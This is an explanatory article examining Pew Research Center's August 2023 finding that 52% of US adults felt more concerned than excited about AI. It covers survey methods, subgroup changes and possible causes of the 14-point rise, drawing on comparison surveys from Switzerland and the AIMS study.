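# Pew's August 2023 Finding That 52% of Americans Were More Concerned Than Excited About AI

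## What Pew asked and what it found

In the summer of 2023, Pew Research Center asked US adults how the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% felt more concerned than excited, 10% felt more excited than concerned, and 36% felt both equally. When Pew asked the same question in December 2022, the figures were 38%, 15% and 46%. The share who felt more concerned than excited had risen by 14 percentage points in about eight months.

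Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan organization that polls Americans on politics, religion, science and other subjects. It takes no policy positions, and its main funder is its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew researchers Alec Tyson and Emma Kikuchi reported the result in a short article, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, on 28 August 2023. Tyson told TechNewsWorld that the rise in concern was "a notable shift in public opinion".

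### The panel behind the figure

The answers came from the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who repeatedly answer Pew's surveys. This survey, Wave 132, ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, Pew has recruited since 2018 by writing to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, enclosing a small payment, and asking the adult with the next birthday to take part. Estimates of the file's coverage range from the low 90s to 98% of the population. Before 2018 Pew called random telephone numbers, and about 2,800 of the 12,932 active members in August 2023 were recruited in those years. Members answer online, in English or Spanish, and Pew pays them $5 to $20 per survey. It supplies a tablet and a connection to anyone without internet at home.

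Pew invited all 12,932 active members to Wave 132, and 11,201 completed it, a response rate of 87%. That rate covers only people who had already joined. The cumulative response rate, which counts from Pew's first contact, was 3%. It is the product of four rates: about 11% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 71% of those it then invited agreed to join, 49% of those who joined were still active in August 2023, and 87% of the active members completed the wave.

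A rate that low does not by itself make a survey wrong, but it misleads if people who stay on a panel feel differently about AI from people of the same age, schooling and party who never joined. To reduce this problem, Pew weights the responses, adjusting each respondent's influence so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. College graduates, for instance, made up half of the August respondents (5,565 of 11,201), well above their share of US adults, so weighting reduces their influence. Pew starts from each member's chance of selection, fits the sample to benchmarks for age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party, religion, voter registration, volunteering and frequency of internet use, then trims the most extreme weights. Of these benchmarks, only internet use comes close to measuring attitudes to technology. If keen survey-takers are also unusually at ease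 with computers, weighting probably only partly corrects for that.

### The question and its earlier versions

Before asking about AI, Pew told respondents that it "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. It then asked whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. The 52% figure comes from the next question, which asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel overall. Respondents could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". The survey randomized the order of the first two options to avoid favoring whichever came first, and always listed the third one last.

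Pew asked the question the same way in December 2022. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132*, a topline (a list of survey questions with their results), shows the December 2022 and August 2023 results side by side under a single wording. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported the December results and printed the same definition of AI, preceding question and answer options.

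| Survey dates | Respondents | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% | under 1% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 1% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 2% |

The November 2021 wave is less comparable. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022) uses the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" in both the definition and the question. The preceding question also differed, with half the respondents judging whether technology has had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society and the other half judging the same about science. Perhaps "computer programs" sounds tamer than "AI" alone. The 37% and 38% results are close, which suggests that the new wording had little effect, though it could also have hidden a small real change.

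Some coverage measures the rise from 2021. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023), for example, gives an increase of 15 points, from 37% to 52%. The arithmetic is right, but the 14-point rise since December 2022 is the better figure because the question stayed the same over that period.

The same question can bring different things to mind at different times. In its definition of AI, Pew mentioned recognizing speech and pictures, but not writing essays. Someone who thought of spam filters in December may well have thought of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, by August.

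### Where ChatGPT falls in the timeline

Pew measured both the 38% and the 52% after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Pew began its December survey 12 days later. Only the 2021 survey came before the release, and the concerned share barely moved between that survey and December 2022. Almost the whole rise happened while ChatGPT was already open to the public.

The December wave came before most of the attention to ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) introduced the tool as a free "research preview", and according to an account of the company quoted by Willison (2023), many employees did not notice the launch. OpenAI's president said it had one million users within five days, ten times the highest guess in an office betting pool. That was still small compared with the roughly 260 million adults in the US, so few of Pew's respondents can have tried ChatGPT by mid-December.

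Other answers from that wave also suggest limited familiarity with AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023), 66% of those asked had heard nothing at all about AI writing news articles, 68% about AI chatbots for mental health, and 55% about AI making images from keywords. Pew put each question to half the sample. Seven months later, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023), 24% of the adults who had heard of ChatGPT had used it.

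Press accounts often link the rise in concern to ChatGPT's release. Church Times, covering a later Pew survey, wrote that growing concern mirrors the growth of the technology, "including the launch of ChatGPT in 2022". The two may be connected, but the survey dates alone cannot establish that. Pew found no visible shift in opinion two weeks after the launch and a large shift eight months after it.

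### Could the method have produced the rise?

Chance is easy to rule out because the margin of sampling error for both the December and August waves is 1.4 points at the 95% level. If Pew repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should land within 1.4 points of what it would get by asking every US adult. This margin allows for weighting, which makes estimates less precise. A simple random sample of 11,201 people would have a margin of about 0.9 points.

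A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, since both results carry error. For two separate samples the margin of the difference is

√(1.4² + 1.4²) = √3.92 ≈ 2 points.

The 14-point rise is seven times its margin of error. By the same formula, the change from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 has a margin of about 2.1 points (the 2021 survey's own margin was 1.6), so it could easily be noise.

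However, the December and August samples consisted largely of the same people, which makes the true margin of error on the change smaller still. If the panel contained slightly too many worried people in December, most of them were still there in August, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the excess.

Pew's tables do not give the overlap directly, but they set a floor for it. Pew invited every active member to both waves. It ran one recruitment in between, in April and May 2023, and 571 of the people who joined then were active in August. So at most 571 of the August respondents were new. Everyone else was already on the panel in December, when 1,444 of its 12,448 members are missing from the results. Even if every one of those 1,444 answered in August, that leaves

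11,201 − 571 − 1,444 = 9,186

people who answered both times, or 82% of the August sample. This is a calculation from Pew's tables and not a figure that Pew published. It assumes that nobody who had left the panel came back in the meantime, which is consistent with the tables: the number of active members from every earlier recruitment fell slightly. The real overlap is probably higher, since people who skip one survey are likelier to skip the next.

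New, more worried respondents cannot plausibly account for the whole 14-point rise from 38% to 52%. If the returning 82% of respondents had stayed at 38% and all of the remaining 18% had chosen the concerned answer, the total would have been only 49%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the survey weights, but it strongly suggests that many of the same people changed their answer. Pew also used the same benchmark sources for weighting in both waves, apart from a new one for volunteering.

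The overlap doesn't correct for the absence of people who never joined the panel or who dropped out. If panel members are more or less concerned than the public in a way that weighting misses, the 52% is off by that amount. The 14-point change is less vulnerable to this error because a constant difference cancels out. It would be misleading only if the events of 2023 affected panel members differently from everyone else.

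Repeated interviewing could have changed panel members' answers, an effect pollsters call panel conditioning. In December 2022 these people had answered many questions on AI, including a quiz on which everyday products use it and items on skin cancer screening and surgical robots. Some may have followed the subject more closely afterwards as a result. Pew Research Center lists twelve more waves between the December and August surveys, though not all of them went to every member. The published totals do not separate panel conditioning from a change in the wider public. One check would be to compare members who joined in 2023, and so had never seen the December questions, with everyone else.

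The rest of the questionnaire had changed as well. The December wave opened with questions about taking risks and enjoying new technology, and much of what followed was about AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132 Religion Spirituality and Non-Religion Survey* (2023) shows that the August wave was mainly about God, the soul and contact with the dead. If those questions came first, they might have made people less favorable toward AI. This is unlikely to explain much, since Pew found 51% in August 2024 in a wave devoted to AI, and 52% again in June 2026.

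### What the answer leaves out

The question asked which feeling was stronger, not how strong it was, so the 52% can include both people who were slightly uneasy and people who were very worried. In 2021, Pew used a finer scale to ask about six things that AI might do, with five possible answers from "very excited" to "very concerned". For AI that handles customer service calls, 28% were somewhat concerned and 19% very concerned. For AI that makes important life decisions for people, 23% were somewhat concerned and 52% very concerned. Without such a scale on the general question, the 14-point rise could mean either that people's feelings shifted slightly toward concern or that people became much more worried.

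The question is also about daily life, so it is a poor measure of fears about catastrophe. In 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer was job loss (19%), followed by surveillance, hacking and privacy (16%) and a lack of human connection (12%). Another 8% said that AI would become too powerful and outsmart people, or about 3% of all adults. Pew collected these answers before ChatGPT was released, and the mix may have changed by 2023. Someone can also fear a disaster and still name jobs first when asked about daily life.

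The 52% figure leaves out the 36% who felt equally concerned and excited. Together, the two groups make up the 88% who felt at least as much concern as excitement, up only 4 points from 84% in December 2022. Over the same period, the share who felt both equally fell 10 points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell 5. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in any direction.

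Not all of the 88% should be counted as worried, though. The question had no option for people who felt little of either emotion or had no view, and some of them probably chose "equally". In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt in eight areas, such as health, customer service and the privacy of personal information. Those questions included a "not sure" option, which between 35% and 49% chose, depending on the area.

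## Which groups became more concerned

Concern rose by a similar amount in almost every group that Pew reported, though the groups started at very different levels. In August 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of adults under 30. Most of that gap already existed in December 2022.

The table below gives the percentage of each group who answered "more concerned than excited". The age figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). For gender and education, the 2021 figures come from *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) and the 2023 figures from *From Awareness to Regulation, What Americans Think about AI* (Anderson, 2024). Pew's report on the December 2022 survey did not break this question down by gender, education or party, so changes for those groups are measured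 from 2021, before the question wording changed slightly.

| Group | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | +15 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | +11 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | +14 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | +18 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | +18 |
| Men | 34% | – | 48% | +14 |
| Women | 40% | – | 56% | +16 |
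| High school or less | 41% | – | 55% | +14 |
| Some college | 38% | – | 54% | +16 |
| College graduate | 34% | – | 49% | +15 |
| Postgraduate degree | 29% | – | 48% | +19 |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 45% | – | 59% | +14 |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 31% | – | 46% | +15 |

### Age

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose 13 points among those under 30, 14 points among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 points in each of the two older groups. In the year before that, no age group had moved more than 2 points.

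The slightly larger rise among people over 50 could easily be noise. Kennedy and colleagues put the December margin of sampling error at 4.3 points for adults under 30, who numbered only 930 in the sample, and at 2.5 points for each of the two oldest groups. If the August margins were similar, the change among young adults has a margin of about 6 points and the change in an older group about 3.5. The 3-point difference between those two changes then has a margin of

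√(6.1² + 3.5²) ≈ 7 points.

The overlap between the two samples makes the true margin smaller, but it probably still exceeds 3 points.

Which age group's concern rose most also depends on the measure. Relative to its starting level, concern rose most among young adults, from 29% to 42%, an increase of 45%. In the oldest group it rose from 45% to 61%, an increase of 36%. But relative to the share of people who were not yet mostly concerned, the oldest group moved the most, gaining 16 of a possible 55 points, compared with 13 of a possible 71 for the youngest. Both measures are valid, so claims that one age group led the rise deserve little weight.

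The age groups differed more in how their excitement changed. The share who were more excited than concerned fell by 2 points among adults under 30 (from 19% to 17%), by 5 among those aged 30 to 49, by 7 among those aged 50 to 64 and by 6 among those 65 and over. The remainder, nearly all of whom felt both equally, shrank by 9 to 11 points in every group. Concern among young adults therefore rose mainly because fewer of them felt both equally, while excitement among older people, already low, roughly halved. By August only 4% of people aged 65 and over were more excited than concerned, or one for every 15 who were more concerned, compared with about one for every 2.5 among adults under 30.

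### Party, gender and education

Republicans were more concerned than Democrats both before and after the rise. Rainie and colleagues reported that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, counting independents who lean toward a party. By August 2023, the Democratic share had reached 46%, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). They also report that the Republican share fell 9 points after 2023, to 50% in 2025, which puts it at about 59% in 2023. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025) gives the 59% figure directly, but at one point credits the question to Gallup, another polling organization.

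By August 2023, concern had risen 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties barely changed, from 14 points to 13.

Republicans are older than Democrats on average, but age can explain only part of the gap in concern between the parties. In 2021, 31% of the youngest age group and 43% of the oldest were more concerned than excited. Even if concern had depended on age alone, and every Democrat had been under 30 and every Republican 65 or over, the parties would have differed by 12 points, less than the 14 that Pew found. Both parties include people of all ages, so the true contribution of age must be much smaller.

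Women were 6 points more likely than men to be mostly concerned in 2021 and 8 points more likely in August 2023. Both gaps are calculated from rounded percentages, so the 2-point difference is weak evidence that the gap grew.

Education is the only trait for which the gap between groups may have narrowed. Among people with a postgraduate degree, the least concerned group in 2021, the share who were more concerned than excited rose 19 points, from 29% to 48% in August 2023. It rose 14 points among those with a high school education or less, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 12 points to 7. That narrowing is plausible but not established, because the 5-point difference between the two changes has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. This estimate uses Pew's published margins for 2021 and assumes that the August 2023 margins matched those of December 2022.

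### Views on eight specific uses

Pew had eight questions on whether AI helps or hurts. It asked one half of the August sample four of them and the other half the remaining four, with about 5,600 people in each half. The results are in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

| Area | Helps more | Hurts more | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People finding products and services online | 49% | 15% | 35% |
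| Companies making safe cars and trucks | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Doctors providing quality care | 37% | 20% | 42% |
| People taking care of their health | 33% | 19% | 47% |
| People finding accurate information online | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Police maintaining public safety | 24% | 26% | 49% |
| Companies providing quality customer service | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| People keeping personal information private | 10% | 53% | 37% |

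More people said AI helps than said it hurts in five of the eight areas. Opinion was about even on policing, negative on customer service and very negative on privacy. Averaged over the eight areas, 31% said AI helps more, 27% said it hurts more and 41% were not sure. "Not sure" was the most common answer in six of the areas.

This result is compatible with the 52%, though it looks milder. The eight questions are about what AI "is doing" now, while the general question is about its increased use. Someone may like a shopping site's product recommendations and still dislike the direction AI is going. The eight areas also leave out employment, the most common reason for concern people gave in 2021. A simple average gives online shopping the same weight as privacy, which few people would do when deciding how they feel about AI overall.

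The topline includes only August 2023 results for these items, so they cannot show which uses people had turned against as concern rose.

Differences by education are larger on specific uses of AI than on the general question. Pew Research Center found that 46% of college graduates thought AI was doing more to help than hurt doctors in giving good care, compared with 32% of people without a degree. Graduates and people with higher incomes were also more positive about most of the other uses, and men tended to be more positive than women. Privacy was the main exception to the education and income pattern, as 59% of graduates said AI does more harm than good in that area, compared with 50% of those without a degree.

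Graduates may know more about where AI is used. In the December 2022 quiz on everyday products, Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% of people with a postgraduate degree and 46% of other college graduates identified all six uses of AI, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. A person who knows that a shop's recommendations rely on records of past purchases has a reason both to find AI useful and to worry about privacy. Graduates may also be less inclined to answer "not sure", which would raise their numbers on whichever side is more popular.

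### How much people had heard about AI

Pew weighted both samples to the same benchmarks, so the rise cannot have come from, say, an older or more Republican sample. But Pew does not weight on awareness of AI, which changed over those eight months as AI spread through the news. In principle, the total could have risen because more people moved into an awareness group that was already worried.

The table below groups respondents by how much they said they had heard about AI. The last row contains estimates of concern calculated from Pew's other figures.

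| Heard about AI | Share of adults, Dec 2022 | Share of adults, Aug 2023 | Concerned, Dec 2022 | Concerned, Aug 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 59% | 56% | 39% | 58% |
| Nothing at all | 15% | 10% | about 46% | about 40% |

Between December and August, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose 16 points among those who had heard a lot about it and 19 points among those who had heard a little. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) gives August margins of error of 2.4 points for those who had heard a lot (4,140 respondents) and 1.9 points for those who had heard a little (6,250). Among those who had heard a lot, the share more excited than concerned fell from 23% to 15%.

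The 46% follows from the December total. If 38% of all adults were mostly concerned, the people who had heard nothing must account for whatever the other two groups do not:

(38 − 0.26 × 31 − 0.59 × 39) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 46%.

The same calculation for August gives about 40%. These estimates are imprecise because dividing by a small group magnifies rounding errors. Rounding alone would allow anything from about 40% to 55% in December and from about 25% to 50% in August. The August group also had only 789 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. Concern among people who had heard nothing probably rose less than in the other groups, and it may not have risen at all. This group also shrank by about a third between December and August, so the people who remained may never have been typical of the original group.

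Now apply the August group sizes to the December opinions. This shows what the total would have been if awareness had grown as it did, while each awareness group kept its earlier level of concern:

0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46 ≈ 36.7.

The three rounded shares add up to only 99%, and correcting for that gives about 37%. The actual December figure was 38%, so the composition effect (the change in a total that comes from groups changing size) was about −1 point. By this estimate, the growth in awareness should have made the public very slightly less concerned, because the group that grew, people who had heard a lot, was the least concerned of the three in December. Higher concern within the groups accounted for slightly more than the full 14-point rise.

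This result holds despite the weak estimate for people who had heard nothing about AI. Even if none of them had been mostly concerned in December, the change in group sizes would have added only about 1 percentage point to the total. Calculating the effect with December group sizes and August opinions instead also gives a figure close to zero.

Self-reported awareness is a rough measure, since people differ in what they count as "a lot". In December, 37% of men but only 17% of women said they had heard a lot about AI. The gap was narrower on the quiz, where 38% of men and 23% of women got everything right. Kennedy and colleagues found that self-reported awareness loosely tracked knowledge, as 47% of those who had heard a lot identified all six uses, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing. Concern in December followed a similar pattern when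 people were sorted by quiz score, at 31% among high scorers, 39% in the middle and 42% among low scorers. The August questions on AI did not include the quiz, so the composition calculation cannot be repeated with tested knowledge.

People also moved between the groups, which could raise concern within a group even if nobody changed their mind. If the extra 7% of adults who had heard a lot by August had come from the other two groups and kept their December opinions, concern among people who had heard a lot would have risen from 31% to about 33% or 34%, far short of 47%. More people may have switched groups than the net change, but switching groups without changing opinions cannot alter the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited.

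Hearing more about AI could still have affected some people's opinions, because the calculation assumes that a person who moves from "a little" to "a lot" takes on the typical opinion of the new group. Someone who followed the news in spring 2023 and became alarmed by it would appear in the data as a rise in concern among people who had heard a lot. The categories are also wide enough that a person could answer "a little" in both waves after hearing only about robot vacuum cleaners in the first and a good deal about chatbots in the second.

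Pew could use its individual records to distinguish between some of these possibilities. At least 82% of the August respondents had also answered in December, so Pew could check whether people whose reported awareness rose became concerned at a higher rate than people whose reported awareness stayed the same.

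## What the evidence says about the cause

Concern rose between Pew's surveys of mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, but Pew did not ask people why their feelings had changed. ABA Journal's *More Americans are concerned about AI's role in daily life* quotes Pew on worries it had found earlier, including a wish to keep humans in control of AI and caution about its pace in medicine. Those are reasons for concern, but they don't explain why the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose 14 points between December and August.

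One explanation is that people reacted to what the new chatbots could do and to public warnings about them. In March 2023, academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) made people more aware of the limits and risks of automated decisions.

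Technology analyst Rob Enderle blamed the news, arguing in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* that media companies earn money from attention and that stories about risks attract more of it than stories about benefits.

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thought the meaning of "AI" had changed. He told TechNewsWorld that the term is old but "what people consider to be AI is new", and that people who answered in 2021 had very different technologies in mind. He also blamed negative headlines and the White House's emphasis on risk, so he did not see the change in meaning as competing with the other explanations.

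### Whether the word changed its meaning

On Castro's account, people's feelings about credit scoring and product recommendations could have stayed the same while "AI" came to mean something more alarming. There is some evidence that the word's meaning did change. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) compared the vocabulary of tweets tagged #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence before and after ChatGPT's release. The most distinctive words before the release included "data", "datascience" and "bigdata". Afterwards they included "openai" and "gpt", along with cryptocurrency terms such as "memecoins".

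A better test is to keep the definition fixed, ask about the same tasks before and after ChatGPT's release, and see whether opinion still changes. Baumann and colleagues did this in Switzerland. They surveyed 1,514 people between 20 January and 12 February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and another 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023, around the time of Pew's August survey. Both samples had quotas for age, gender and language region, and the survey company also weighted them on education and political orientation.

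Everyone first read that AI meant software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. The examples were things like Siri, self-driving cars, Amazon's recommendations and facial recognition. The text told respondents to set aside "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet from the Terminator films. They then judged seven decisions that an AI system might make:

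- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from someone's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing whom to interview for a job from their CVs
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, and how they would divide the work between humans and AI. The table averages their answers over the seven scenarios and leaves out the 2% or fewer who did not know.

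| Answer | Jan–Feb 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptability of an AI decision** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| **Best way to decide** | | |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
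| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The share of people who rejected AI outright rose by 6 points, and the share who wanted it kept out of the decision altogether rose by more than 7. The combined share giving either "not acceptable" answer rose less, from about 47% to 52%, so part of the change was probably people who already had doubts becoming more firmly opposed. In both waves, most people wanted humans and AI to share the work.

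Acceptance was lowest for prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring, but outright rejection also grew for detecting fake news and pricing insurance, which people had been much more willing to accept. Average acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four or five of the seven scenarios (Baumann and colleagues give both counts), and people wanted more human control than before in five.

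The average level of human control that people wanted over loan decisions rose from 2.55 in 2022 to 2.81 in 2023, on a four-step scale from AI alone to humans alone. Deciding on a loan from someone's credit history was the same task in both years and has little to do with chatbots, so the rise counts somewhat against the idea that only the label changed.

The fixed definition does not rule out Castro's explanation, though. People can read a definition and still picture something else, and someone who had heard all spring about ChatGPT's mistakes may well have imagined ChatGPT handling the loan. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the definition worked, and that changing ideas of what counts as AI may explain part of the shift. They recommend giving different respondents different definitions, which would measure the effect directly. Pew asked about AI in general, so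 its respondents could picture a far wider range of things than people asked about loans.

The Swiss results also cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the drop. Each wave had new respondents, so the researchers could not track changes in individuals' views, and weighting balances two samples only on the traits it covers. They also lacked a comparison group that had lived through the same 17 months without hearing of ChatGPT, since 96% of their respondents had heard of it by summer 2023. Asking about an unrelated technology, such as gene editing, in both waves would have helped. If acceptance of gene editing had fallen too, a general loss of trust in technology would be the more likely cause.

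The Swiss pattern also differs from the American one, so what happened in Switzerland may not be quite what happened in the United States. Swiss respondents with university degrees held fairly steady, while people with less education became more critical. Acceptance fell significantly among Swiss women in five scenarios, but among Swiss men only for loans. In Pew's data, concern rose about as much among men as among women, and at least as much among people with postgraduate degrees as among everyone else.

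American evidence with fixed definitions comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covers attitudes to AI and to the possibility that it could have feelings. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 new ones in April and May 2023. They recruited both samples from commercial survey panels and balanced them against census figures. The share who agreed that robots or AIs may be harmful rose on all three versions of the question:

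| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to…" | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 |
| future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |

The AIMS definition was much broader than the Swiss one. It covered intelligent entities that "may exist now or in the future", including virtual copies of human brains, so respondents in 2021 could already have had very advanced machines in mind. People still saw more danger in 2023 than in 2021. It would be surprising if a change in what people understood by AI were enough to produce a shift under both the modest Swiss definition and the expansive AIMS one.

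Anthis and colleagues also asked how far AI systems can think analytically. The average rating rose from 62.7 to 67.1 out of 100, which fits the view that people were responding to greater apparent ability. But between May and July 2023, the researchers asked a separate sample the same question about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the average was only 57.7. Either Americans were not very impressed by the new technology, or the broad definition of AI made them think of more advanced machines.

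Like the Swiss study, AIMS has the weakness of using separate samples and no comparison group. Its samples also came from panels that people mostly join by choice, whereas Pew recruits its panel members at random.

### When opinion turned

Two American surveys from spring 2023 give a rough indication of whether concern about AI jumped after a particular event. A poll repeated every month through early 2023 could show this more precisely.

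Morning Consult, a polling company, interviewed 2,200 adults on 25–27 April for Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023). Of these, 38% said that AI's positives outweigh its negatives, down from 48% in a 2021 poll. The shares who expected future uses of AI to benefit personal safety, national security or personal privacy each fell by 5 to 7 points. The AIMS survey also found an increase in perceived harm at about the same time.

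Both comparisons start in 2021, so on their own they cannot rule out a slow decline that began before ChatGPT. Pew's figures make that unlikely, since the concerned share was almost the same in December 2022 as in November 2021. Together, the surveys suggest that a good part of the change came between mid-December 2022 and late April 2023, but the other surveys' wording differs too much from Pew's to say how large a part.

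The May statement on extinction cannot have influenced the people Morning Consult interviewed in April, though it may have added to the concern Pew measured in August. The March letter came early enough to affect both surveys. In another AIMS survey between May and July, 69% supported the six-month pause the letter called for, and 66% did so when the question included the critics' side.

But agreement with a warning is weak evidence that the warning changed anyone's mind. The public was already open to drastic restrictions before the letter. In late 2021, 58% of AIMS respondents wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. The forecasters Anthis and colleagues asked to predict this figure expected about 24%. By spring 2023 support had risen to 61.5%, though the rise was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

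In the Morning Consult poll, respondents' reported knowledge of AI barely changed between 2021 and 2023, even as their opinion of it worsened. This agrees with the calculation from Pew's data that growing awareness alone did not produce the rise in concern.

### Personal use of chatbots

People might have tried ChatGPT and disliked what they found. Too few had tried it for this to explain the whole rise. By late July 2023, only 24% of the adults who had heard of it had used it. About three-quarters of the respondents to Pew Research Center's survey that month had heard of it (3,813 of 5,057, before weighting), so the users made up roughly

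0.24 × 0.75 ≈ 18%

of all adults. Suppose that these people had matched the national average in December, when 38% were more concerned than excited, and that every one of the others then became mostly concerned. The national figure would have risen by

0.18 × 62 ≈ 11 points,

to 49%. Even this absurd scenario falls short of the 52% that Pew recorded a week or two later.

ChatGPT use also grew slowly in the months when concern was rising. Between March and July, among adults who had heard of ChatGPT, the share who had used it to learn something new rose from 14% to 19%, and the share of workers who had used it on the job rose from 12% to 16%. Use for entertainment rose only from 19% to 20%.

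The limited evidence on AI users suggests that they worry less about AI than other people do. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 about how much they worried about eight possible outcomes of AI, including realistic fake photos and audio clips meant to sway an election and robots teaching kindergartners to read. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on worry than people who had not, after controlling for factors such as gender, education, trust in science and views on innovation. Users were also more supportive of further AI development, by 0.86 points on a similar scale.

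The difference in concern is small, and the survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT calms people or calm people are more likely to use it. The sample matched the census on several traits but was not random. Still, neither explanation supports the idea that trying a chatbot made Americans anxious in 2023.

People could react to ChatGPT without using it. Among workers who had heard of it, only 19% told Pew Research Center that chatbots would have a major impact on their own job over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of all adults who had heard of it expected a major impact on software engineers, and 52% expected one on journalists. Much of what people believed about chatbots must have come from other people's accounts. This makes it hard to separate a reaction to the technology from a reaction to the news about it, since someone alarmed by an article on what ChatGPT can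 do is reacting to both.

### News coverage and social media

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) collected 1,682 headlines about AI that ten newspapers published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The number rose from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it, and May 2023 had ten times as many as November 2022. In an automated analysis of the wording, negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%.

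Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, which doesn't fit Castro's remark that Americans "mostly see negative headlines". The study can support a weaker version of the news explanation. Even with no change in tone, five times as many headlines would have meant five times as many negative ones, and bad news tends to make a stronger impression. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that AI's risks can stand out to readers even when the average tone of coverage is neutral.

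Sanguinetti and Palomo also scored each headline for "AI anxiety", their term for presenting AI as an autonomous, alien force. The score combines nine features, including whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it performs human actions, and whether the headline mentions dangers. It rose 61% in the five regional papers and fell 7% in the five national ones. Only two of the ten papers were American. The score rose at the *San Francisco Chronicle* and fell at the *New York Times*. Neither result is strong evidence of what the average American saw, particularly on television.

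Attention to AI also surged on Twitter, but sentiment did not become persistently more negative. Miyazaki and colleagues studied tweets with AI hashtags in a 10% random sample of English-language tweets from May 2020 to April 2023. The number of people posting them climbed rapidly after ChatGPT's release, but average sentiment showed no lasting trend. The only sharp change in sentiment was in tweets about cryptocurrency, which became more positive. The researchers also followed individual users for 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. These users posted more about AI afterwards, but no more negatively.

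This is only weak evidence against a rise in public concern. People who add #AI to a tweet are often enthusiasts or have something to sell, as the cryptocurrency posts suggest, and someone can tweet cheerfully about a chatbot's poem and still worry about where the technology is going. The sample also ends three months before Pew's August survey. The tweets do suggest that the change in mood was not universal, and that the people most engaged with the new tools may mostly not have shared it.

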